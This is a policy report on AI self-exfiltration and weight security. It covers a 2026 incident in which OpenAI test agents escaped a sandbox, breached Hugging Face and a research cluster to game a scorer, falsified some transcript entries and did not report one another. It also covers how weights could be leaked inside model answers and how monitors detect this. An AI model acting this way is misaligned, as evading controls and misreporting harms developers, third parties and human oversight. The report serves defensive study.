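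One successful chain doesn't show how often chains succeed. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rates for the first, second and third copies were 19%, 9% and 6%, again leaving out refusals. The researchers began each stage from a copy that had worked. Without that help, and with one attempt per stage, a full chain would succeed about once in 1,000 tries:

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001.

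An escaped copy could keep trying, though. The number of copies grows only if each one makes, on average, more than one other before somebody shuts it down. At a 6% success rate, each copy would need about 17 attempts, all on servers as weakly protected as these and with enough accelerator memory.

Memory is a much smaller problem for a small model. The 27 billion parameters of Qwen3.6-27B take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a single accelerator, whereas a terabyte of weights needs at least eight of the larger accelerators discussed earlier. Someone could probably release a small self-copying model among badly protected servers today. This experiment wasn't designed to test whether a frontier model could get its own weights out of a well-defended company.

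As these scores rose, companies attached fewer consequences to them. According to the Palisade paper, Anthropic reduced autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" in its safety framework in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases.

### Whether models try

The best-known evidence that models might try to take their weights comes from a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues. They told frontier models that they were about to be replaced, and some models sometimes tried to copy what they took to be their weights to another server. Because the situation was built to tempt the models, the experiment doesn't provide an estimate of how often an agent would do this during ordinary work.

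Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models in a setting closer to a job. They gave the models access to a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure, and more than half tried to replicate themselves. An agent that has to keep a busy service running may have a practical reason to start more copies, so this behaviour need not involve any wish to survive. This report takes both results from the Palisade paper's review of earlier work, and both concern models that their developers have since replaced.

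Palisade's own refusal counts are more recent, but they measure how models respond when asked to copy a model, not what they do when nobody has mentioned copying. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half its runs, while Opus 4.6 refused in a tenth. Some of the prompts presented the job as a security exercise or as research, so agreeing didn't necessarily indicate bad intentions. A high refusal rate would help against a thief who uses the model to steal its weights.

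In practice, agents have escaped from test environments for more mundane reasons. The Decoder, citing METR, reported that Anthropic had described agents that broke out of sandboxes to cheat on their tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Anthropic also reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a sandbox. The Palisade paper treats that escape as proof that a frontier model can find and exploit real security flaws on its own, and notes that it involved no transfer of weights and no replication. The Mythos escape was therefore not self-exfiltration, but the lack of a transfer doesn't by itself show that the model had no access to its weights.

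### The July 2026 break-ins

The incident at OpenAI was much larger, and OpenAI has published a detailed technical report on it. It began during ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access, but they could get software from a package repository that OpenAI ran for them. They used the repository to exchange messages and then to reach the internet.

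| Date in 2026 | What the agents reached | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | The internet, during training | An internal team noticed some of this activity at around the same time |
| June 26 | Administrator rights over the repository | An alert the next day led staff to the test, but on-call responders advised that it didn't need to stop |
| July 4 to 8 | An overload of the repository, then the internet again | Staff found the compromise on July 5, rebuilt the repository and restarted cyber tests on July 7 |
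| July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI was unaware of this |
| July 13 | Administrator rights over the rebuilt repository | OpenAI was unaware of this too |
| July 19 | Administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and 956 stored secrets | An alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster. Hugging Face stores the weights of many open models, so the agents could conceivably have tampered with other developers' models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign of changes to public models or datasets.

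OpenAI did not realise at first that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. The two companies made the connection on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

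METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on an already public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without some of its usual safeguards.

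### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI first said that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. METR gives a slightly different account, in which the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag, the secret text that proved a task was complete. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

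OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. It counted every motive each agent expressed:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it;
- 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts;
- 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials;
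- 44 were exploring opportunistically;
- 25 were following an assignment or division of labour;
- 25 hoped to reset the software they had to attack;
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

None of these categories concerns weights, survival or escape for its own sake. That is decent evidence against a widespread plan to steal weights, though it doesn't rule out a rare one. METR relied on AI agents to read the transcripts and had no time to check the classifications in detail. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation.

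An agent that collects credentials because they might be useful could end up with one that gives access to model weights, even if it has no interest in the weights.

#### Little sign of self-preservation

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs. One received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Many volunteers had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would fail them anyway for having seen the flag too early. But METR also describes an agent with a very large remaining budget that hesitated, then agreed to sacrifice its run after others urged it to.

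These agents would give up their own runs for the group, which suggests they aren't determined to preserve themselves. But agents willing to do that might also help another agent get its weights out. One argument in the earlier debate about legal liability was that an agent may not care what happens to its copies. Yet these agents often helped others running on the same model, even when the help did nothing for their own tasks.

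The agents also did not report one another. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some agents refused to take part on ethical grounds, but most of those that noticed the attack was outside their task continued anyway.

#### How much depended on the circumstances

The agents were most likely to misbehave when they were stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

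(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Training had probably made the research model more likely to probe systems outside its task. OpenAI found that such attempts became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Some of them had earned rewards, so training reinforced them.

The instructions and software around a model also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This is reassuring about customers' agents, but research agents, which work closest to the weights, often run with lighter instructions.

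So in July the agents were willing to go through almost any barrier to finish a task. If a task had required weights, or had seemed to, there is no obvious reason why the same agents would have stopped at the storage system.

### Whether the agents could reach any weights

In its technical report, OpenAI mentions model weights only when describing what it did afterwards. By July 23 it had shut down the work that used the research model's family and locked down the weights. It found one more checkpoint of the family still in light use, which it shut down on July 29. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began changing their keys. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter public account, also describes quarantining the weights. OpenAI does not say in either document whether an agent opened a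 weight file, copied one, or held a credential that could have opened one.

METR's investigation couldn't settle this. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach, and the investigation covered events only up to July 13, six days before the agents took over the research cluster. METR's report doesn't discuss access to weights.

The layout of OpenAI's systems gives some reason to think the weights stayed out of reach. The cluster supported execution servers, the virtual machines where agents' commands ran, and companies normally keep weights elsewhere. OpenAI also found no effect on customer data or its products, but that finding doesn't cover weights.

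Size is another reason to doubt that a full copy left. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives is a 731-megabyte dataset, which agents brought into OpenAI's systems through the repository. A terabyte of weights is nearly 1,400 times as large. Agents did copy the repository's signing key, which can be used to forge administrator credentials, to an outside site. But a key is tiny, so copying one is poor evidence that the agents could have moved a frontier model unnoticed.

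The stored secrets suggest the opposite. They included master keys for the repository and credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also obtained tokens for the service that manages identities and permissions in OpenAI's cloud, and they tested what the tokens allowed. Such a token might give direct access to weight storage or let its holder grant itself that access, but it might equally be limited to the systems that ran the tests.

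OpenAI's clean-up is harder to interpret. It moved checkpoints from their original research locations to restricted storage, which suggests that copies had been less protected before, but doesn't show that the agents could read them. It also changed keys, but companies normally do that after a break-in, whether or not they find signs that someone used the old ones.

Any weights the agents reached might not have been their own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test run on July 19, in which a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. If agents running on that model had opened a checkpoint of the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, they would have obtained another model's weights, and the clause in H.R. 9917 might not have applied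 even without its testing exemption.

Based on the published facts, self-exfiltration in July looks unlikely, but whether the agents had access to weights is still unknown. They may have held a working credential for some weight files without ever looking for the files, which would count as access if access only requires the ability to read them. OpenAI could resolve most of the uncertainty by disclosing whether any of the 956 secrets, or the tokens taken with them, carried permission to read checkpoints, and whether anyone used that permission before the company changed the keys.

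## How developers protect model weights

An AI agent with a stolen credential may still fail to get the weights. The storage system might require a second person's approval, the files might be useless without a key from another system, or the outgoing connection might be too slow to transfer them. Developers have many such measures to choose from, but security specialists designed nearly all of them to stop people rather than AI systems.

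### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The usual reference point is a scale of five security levels from the think tank RAND, each matched to a class of attacker. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and identified 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, ranging from cracking passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the building.

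| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million (insiders have far less but start with access) |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
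| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the attackers matched to its level. SL5 is defined more cautiously and requires only that someone could plausibly claim this about the system.

For each method, the experts estimated how likely one attempt was to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. They gave a crime syndicate a 60–80% chance of finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw, and the same chance of buying an employee's cooperation. A company can't concentrate on one or two of these methods, because an attacker may need only one that works. An attacker with ten independent methods, each with a 20% chance of success, would make progress with at least one of them 89% of the time:

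1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

Each security level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stops nine attacks in ten and the layers fail independently, two layers let through one attack in 100 and four let through one in 10,000. But two layers that rely on the same login system may both fail if an attacker takes over that system.

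The upper levels are less certain than the table suggests. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nevo and colleagues concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop, or until roughly 2029 if companies had started at once. They recommended developing a device that holds the weights and returns only the model's answers, similar to the sealed hardware that banks use for encryption keys. OpenAI proposed related work on trusted computing for AI accelerators in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* and said its proposals would need further research and investment.

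### Finding and encrypting every copy

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which contains the five-day reporting rule, also lists in Appendix 4 security measures for unpublished model weights. A company that signs the Code can replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The checklist includes a register of every device and location that stores the weights, because a company can't protect a checkpoint it has forgotten. Nevo and colleagues point out that one poorly protected copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security, and they recommend keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems. On July 29, six days after OpenAI reported shutting down a model family, it discovered another checkpoint from that family in use. A good register should prevent this kind of surprise.

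Appendix 4 also calls for encryption in storage and in transit. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. The company keeps the keys in a separate system, so a thief who copies only the file can't read it. How much this helps depends on what the company encrypts. If it encrypts whole disks, the files are safe from someone who steals a disk, but the system unlocks them for any authorized user who logs in. If it encrypts each checkpoint with a separate key, a logged-in user also needs permission to use that key.

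The server must decrypt the weights to run the model, and confidential computing secures them while they are decrypted. The chip keeps the working data in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. When the server starts, the chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result. The system that holds the decryption key compares this result with a list of approved software and releases the key only if it finds a match. An intruder who takes over the machine and changes the program therefore doesn't get the key.

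The experts in the RAND study overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. It protects the weights from everything outside the approved program, but not from the program itself. If a flaw in that program lets a user export its memory, the user can obtain the weights even though the hardware is working correctly.

### Limiting who and what can use the weights

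Under two-person approval, an employee can't copy the weights without a colleague's agreement, so a thief has to corrupt or deceive both of them. This works best when few people have access, but experts have disagreed sharply about how few. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

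Narrow interfaces could settle much of that dispute, because most people who work with a model don't need to read its files. A researcher can send the model questions, or submit a training job that runs where the weights are stored and returns a score. The researcher's credential permits only those operations, so a thief who steals it doesn't get the files. Nevo and colleagues want such an interface to have very little code, because each extra feature could introduce a flaw.

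Developers can also set their machines to run only programs on a list of permitted software. The list should identify each program by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, because names are easy to fake. In July, according to OpenAI, an agent tricked the company's package repository into storing the agent's software under the name of a trusted package. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it. A fingerprint check should reject such a substitute.

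Sandboxes vary in strength. A container, the lightest kind, shares the core of the operating system with its host, so a flaw in that core can let the agent escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is harder to escape, though not impossible. Appendix 4 of the Code recommends sandboxes specifically against self-exfiltration, which it treats as an insider threat in which the insider could be the model itself.

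Attackers can also try to reach the weights by entering the building. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of the computer it is plugged into, so even SL3 requires routine searches for unauthorised devices. SL4 bans devices near the machines that hold weights, and SL5 requires everyone who enters to be supervised.

Outside review is supposed to show whether these protections work. At SL3, a company gives an elite external team access to its designs and code and asks the team to attack as an insider would. SL4 adds regular automated and manual attempts to extract the weights. These tests are much more useful than a review of written policies because they can reveal an old folder or a forgotten permission that nobody wrote down.

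### What an outbound rate limit buys

Weights are much larger than almost anything else an employee or agent needs to send out. A company can exploit this by capping how much data leaves the systems that hold them. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. Network speeds are often in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so at one gigabit per second the transfer takes

(2 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^9 = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

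At one megabyte per second, it takes

(2 × 10^12) ÷ 10^6 = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

| Outbound limit | Two terabytes | Half a terabyte, after compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 0.1 megabytes per second | 231 days | 58 days |

A cap on the rate of outbound data slows the theft of weights but doesn't prevent it, so it helps only if the company notices the transfer in time. In 2026, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through a package repository on May 26, and the response that stopped them began 54 days later, on July 19. A connection running at one megabyte per second for all of that time would have carried about 4.7 terabytes, more than two copies of a two-terabyte model. The agents' access was not continuous, and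 there is no evidence that they sent any weights, but the 23 days needed to send one copy at that rate would leave a company little time to detect the theft.

An attacker can also cut the transfer time by three-quarters by compressing the weights to half a terabyte. If the company caps each connection separately, using several at once cuts it further. With four connections at one megabyte per second each, the compressed file gets out in about 35 hours instead of 23 days. The cap therefore has to apply to the total data leaving the protected systems.

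Legitimate traffic is harder to deal with. A public chatbot that sends 10 kilobytes of text a day to each of 100 million users would send out one terabyte a day, and every two days it would send out as much data as its own weights contain. A cap of one megabyte per second would cut off more than 90% of its users' answers. If the company set the cap high enough for the service to work, a thief who hid data in 1% of the traffic could send out the compressed weights in 50 days.

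The same measure works far better for a model that only employees use. A thousand researchers who each need one megabyte of text a day would use one gigabyte in total. At that daily limit, moving two terabytes would take 2,000 days, about five and a half years. Internal models are often a company's newest and least tested, so they are good candidates for a strict cap.

Even there, the company sometimes needs to move weights to another data centre in less than 23 days. It then has to open a faster route or send someone with a drive. The faster route needs its own protection, such as two-person approval and a fixed destination.

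The experts also disagreed about rate limits. Some considered them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The two examples above suggest that both groups could be right about different systems. The SL4 benchmark puts the limits in hardware, which makes them difficult to change remotely. That precaution looks wise, since an agent that can reconfigure a software limit will soon get around it. The agents that took over OpenAI's research cluster had enough control to create new internet-facing connections in the company's cloud.

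### When the insider is the model

RAND's attacker classes consist of people. Insiders share a class with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. Insiders have much less money and technical skill than syndicates, but they have valuable access. An AI agent can have both the access and the skill. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown software flaws during one evaluation and used them in an attack. The RAND experts estimated a 20–40% chance that a crime syndicate had a large supply of such flaws, compared with 60–80% for a major intelligence agency.

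SL3 is therefore probably too low for a company that lets such a model work near its weights, even though SL3 is meant to stop insiders. The company should plan for an insider with some of a state's abilities, at least for attacks through software.

| Measure | Where it enters RAND's scale | What changes when the insider is a model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of all copies | SL2 | Still useful if the agent can't edit the records |
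| Encryption in storage | SL1, in basic form | Little help if the agent's credential allows decryption |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | Holds if the agent takes over the host, but not if it exploits the approved program |
| Approval by more than one person | SL3 | Holds for rare actions that people review properly |
| Strict list of permitted software | SL4 | Weaker, because an agent can do a great deal with permitted tools |
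| Narrow interfaces | SL3 | Hold well, because the agent has no permission to read the files |
| Hardware limits on output | SL4 | Hold well, because the agent's speed doesn't help |
| Guards and locked rooms | SL2 | Matter only if the agent gets a person to help |

The most reliable protections work without having to identify a bad actor. A narrow interface, for example, keeps the weights file from honest and dishonest agents alike. Encryption and ordinary access checks are weaker because they depend on credentials, which an agent may legitimately hold or find. Short-lived credentials that each cover one task would help. Before July, many of OpenAI's research jobs shared the same credential for the package repository, and the agents found a way to turn it into administrator access.

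Human approval also becomes unreliable when agents send requests too quickly. An engineer who receives 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each one, even without breaks. People in that position soon approve everything. A company can avoid this by requiring approval only for rare and serious actions, such as exporting weights, and blocking the rest automatically.

Approval by a second model adds little protection if that model would make the same mistake as the first or go along with it. Two instances of one model may share blind spots, and the agents METR studied in July never reported one another. Developers will still be tempted to let models approve requests, because models could check them faster than people can. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it expects models to do most security work soon, including defending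 against other models.

Background checks and the threat of prison don't work on a model, but a developer can test it in ways no employee would accept. After the July incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and left security infrastructure within reach as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach it in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere, partly because the model may recognise a test. A good score is a reason to trust an agent with more work, but not to let it read its own weights.

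### What the companies say they do

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It lists encryption of unreleased weights in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. OpenAI's older *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* calls protecting these weights "paramount" but notes that researchers still need enough access to do their jobs.

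In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models. By September, it reported encrypting Astra's checkpoints and tightening access to them. It's unclear how this differs from the encryption in the governance framework. Using a separate key for each checkpoint would improve on disk encryption, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it did this.

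OpenAI says its high-risk research jobs may no longer reach the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a controlled service that supplies stored web pages. Their code must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, which the jobs can't change. OpenAI also checks the connections it still allows for unusual volumes of outgoing data. These changes address the route the agents took in July. They would also make it harder to send weights out, although the company's technical report gives no figure for a limit on outgoing data.

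In May 2025, when Anthropic strengthened security for Claude Opus 4, it said it was limiting outbound traffic from the environments that held the model's weights, so that their size would make them harder to steal. It also described two-person authorisation for access to weights and a list of permitted software on staff computers. However, the standard it was applying did not cover sophisticated insiders who had access to the systems that process weights, or could request it, and a capable research agent largely fits that description. Anthropic has since revised its safety policy, so the exclusion may no longer apply.

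Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly in the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It recommended higher security levels for more dangerous capabilities, up to roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. This suits the risk, because a model that can do the researchers' work will probably need much of their access. But these levels are targets, and outsiders still need evidence that the company has met them.

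There is little evidence of how well developers protect model weights. OpenAI cites international security standards and SOC 2 Type II reports, in which outside auditors check whether a company's stated controls operated over a period of time. Those audits can reveal that a company ignores its own rules, but they don't show whether the rules would stop an intelligence agency or a model like Astra. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings about the July incident, which is useful but isn't a general test of how well OpenAI protects weights.

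In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a typical AI company using public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. They assumed that it had some combination of bandwidth controls, multi-person access rules, hardware security keys and separate networks, but warned that not every developer has all of these.

Carlucci and colleagues found that the documents describe the controls fairly thoroughly but often don't identify who decides what the controls should allow. For protecting weights, who decides matters as much as the technology. Suppose a team loosens one permission each month, and each change looks reasonable to its reviewer. After a year, agents may be able to reach files that nobody would have opened to them in a single decision. The researchers accept that companies may have someone responsible for preventing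 this, but the public record doesn't show who.

### Two security cases in October 2026

In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not exposed model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

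If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its weights worked. Office systems still matter, because internal messages can contain passwords or reveal who has access to what. The RAND experts gave a crime syndicate a 60–80% chance of making progress by the same route, through the services and equipment a company buys from others.

The other case involved a person, an OpenAI engineer whom the authorities arrested on October 9 on an accusation of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights. The engineer later pleaded not guilty. Encryption and rate limits can't stop a microphone from recording a discussion of how the company protects its weights, or details of a model's design that a person could remember and repeat. A microphone couldn't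 record the weights themselves, which are two terabytes of numbers.

Both assurances about weights came from the companies themselves. They are plausible because neither route led directly to the weights, but finding no sign of access does not prove that there was none.

### What protection costs

Most of the measures above slow down researchers at AI companies, who want to copy checkpoints, attach new tools and start experiments without asking anyone. Nevo and colleagues expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels. The measures that would reduce them most were also the most controversial among their experts.

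Security measures can disrupt a developer's own research, as they did at OpenAI in 2026. After the July incident, the company paused all use of its frontier models in research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each job before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It paused its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on August 28. On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

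Monitoring agents also takes computing power for as long as they run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its agents takes about 20% as much computing power as running them, which means roughly 200 more accelerators for every 1,000 that run monitored agents. The company can't use those 200 for research or to serve paying customers.

Protecting weights accounts for only part of this cost. OpenAI was also trying to stop its agents from attacking other companies, which would have required better sandboxes and monitoring even if the weights had been safe. Some protections are fairly cheap, such as deleting unneeded copies and withdrawing unused permissions. These take staff time but shouldn't slow most experiments. Nevo and colleagues thought companies could carry out most of their urgent recommendations within about a year.

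The expensive measures also delay safety research, which often needs close access to a model's internals and runs on the same clusters as other work. When OpenAI began moving paused Astra jobs into its new, more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment work.

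## How anyone would know that it had happened

Officials would have to prove three things to use the weight-access clause: that something opened the weights, that the AI system was responsible, and that it lacked permission. The evidence for each comes from different records, nearly all of which the company keeps.

### Whether the weights were accessed

When a credential opens a file, a storage system can log the time, the file's name and how much data the system sent. The amount helps distinguish a partial read from a full copy. An agent that read 200 megabytes of a one-terabyte checkpoint does not have a working model, but one that read the whole terabyte might, and investigators should check the outgoing traffic next.

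Each log covers only the system that produces it, so investigators also need the company's register of weight copies to check that every place holding a copy has a log.

Since the July incident, OpenAI has been adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. A fake checkpoint that no job needs would make a good tripwire, because anything that opened it would probably have been looking for weights. But the file would contain no real weights, so opening it would not satisfy the clause in H.R. 9917.

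Records can also disappear. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* warns that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company becomes aware of it, so it asks companies to track relevant information in advance and keep it for at least five years. H.R. 9917 requires a company to preserve weights and telemetry only after a shutdown order, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers the access after 60 would already have lost the best evidence.

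Other authorities can step in, but usually after an incident is public. In August, Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. A rule requiring companies to keep weight-access logs for a year or two would cost little and would work even if nobody noticed the incident quickly.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

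An intruder that controls an inference server can hide the weights in the model's answers to users, a few bits at a time, instead of sending out a file. For example, where "big" and "large" would both fit in a sentence, the server could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer could then collect the answers and decode them.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a way to detect this. A model's software picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, it should pick almost the same tokens again. The company logs all three with each answer, and a separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample. The server already has the full answer, so it can check every token in one pass, which takes less computing power than generating the answer did.

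The match is imperfect because accelerators may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. In the experiments, this left the choice of token uncertain about 2% of the time. An attacker can still hide information in those uncertain choices, but with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the check cut the amount an attacker could send to under 0.5% of what was possible without it. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

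The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. For 500-token answers, the first rate would mean up to five false flags per answer, and the second would mean one in every 20 answers. The paper also doesn't explain how a company should combine many slightly suspicious tokens into a decision.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, proposed a solution to that second problem. Their monitor first learns from normal answers how often mismatches occur, especially where the model's top choices were not close. It then keeps a score that starts at 1. The score rises when answers contain more of these mismatches than normal, and otherwise falls or stays the same. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If future traffic resembles the normal sample, the chance that it ever raises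 a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs.

The test used simulated streams of 250 answers and two attackers, one who did not know the seed and a stronger one who did. The stronger attacker changed a token only when the top two choices were nearly tied, where a mismatch would not look suspicious.

| Model | Streams caught, attacker without the seed | Median answers before the alarm | Streams caught, attacker with the seed |
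|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 6 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 9 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 14 | 0% |

The last column gives results for the fastest leak tested with the seed. Slower leaks were harder to catch. The monitor raised no false alarms. The earlier method, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, missed every attack without the seed and flagged nearly all the normal streams. That comparison is a little unfair to the earlier method, since its paper never recommended that setting.

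An intruder that controls the server can probably get the seed, because the server needs it to choose tokens. The last column is therefore the more worrying one. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the undetected attacker sent 0.0304 bits per token. The chatbot in the earlier example, which sends out a terabyte of text a day, produces about 250 billion tokens at four bytes each. At that rate, the attacker could send

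0.0304 × (2.5 × 10^11) ÷ 8 ≈ 9.5 × 10^8 bytes a day,

or just under one gigabyte. A one-terabyte model would take nearly three years, by which time it would be badly out of date. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens, and a stolen key might open an encrypted copy of the weights somewhere else.

Both methods depend on the logs and the checking server being trustworthy, and neither would detect an agent copying files over another connection. They also can't show whether the model behaved well, because they test only whether the server ran it correctly. If an honest server ran a model that could read its own weights and chose to reveal them, the second run would produce the same answer and the check would pass.

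### Whether the AI system did it

A storage log records which credential was used to open a file, but a person, an agent or a thief could have used it. To trace the access to an agent, investigators have to combine several records. The storage log might show that a credential was used to open a checkpoint at 2:02 p.m. The execution server's log might show which job ran a command with that credential at the same moment. The inference server's log would show which model wrote the command and the prompt that led to it. Investigators need to identify the model because the clause covers only a system's access to its own weights.

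When jobs share a credential, like the one for OpenAI's package repository, an entry in the storage log doesn't identify which job made the request. If 500 jobs use the same credential, any of them could have made it, and investigators have to rely on timing. OpenAI's agents also created their own accounts, and responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts. A log entry under one of those account names would not have identified any person or job.

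Investigators can sometimes get around this by matching evidence from different sources. When OpenAI reported the stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already changed two of them. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's repository and the same outside storage account during its investigation. Together, these matches were much stronger evidence than any one log entry.

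Records of an agent's own actions are useful but not always reliable. METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied from the July incident. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people, and they showed little interest in altering their written reasoning. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Investigators should compare an agent's transcript with records from machines the agent could not control.

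Even a complete set of logs may not show who was behind the access. They point to whoever made the copy, which could be an agent following an employee's instructions or an employee persuaded by an agent. Speed is not a reliable clue either. Bollinger and colleagues rate continuous activity at an inhuman pace as a low-value sign of runaway AI because it is easy to mimic.

A reporting rule that covers theft by anyone, like the one in the EU Code, avoids much of this difficulty. Under H.R. 9917, the company could wait to report until it had ruled out a human thief.

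### Whether it had permission

Investigators need to know what the agent was allowed to do when it opened the file. Companies tighten permissions after an incident, so the current settings may be misleading. The company should keep dated records of its access settings, the agent's instructions and any approvals. These records can show whether the settings and the instructions conflicted, but not which of the two counts as authorisation.

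Companies could help by recording in advance which jobs may open which checkpoints. Officials could then compare that list with the access log instead of relying on a manager's memory of what the company had meant to allow. The list would have to change with the research, so it would work best if the storage system also used it to grant access.

### What outsiders could see

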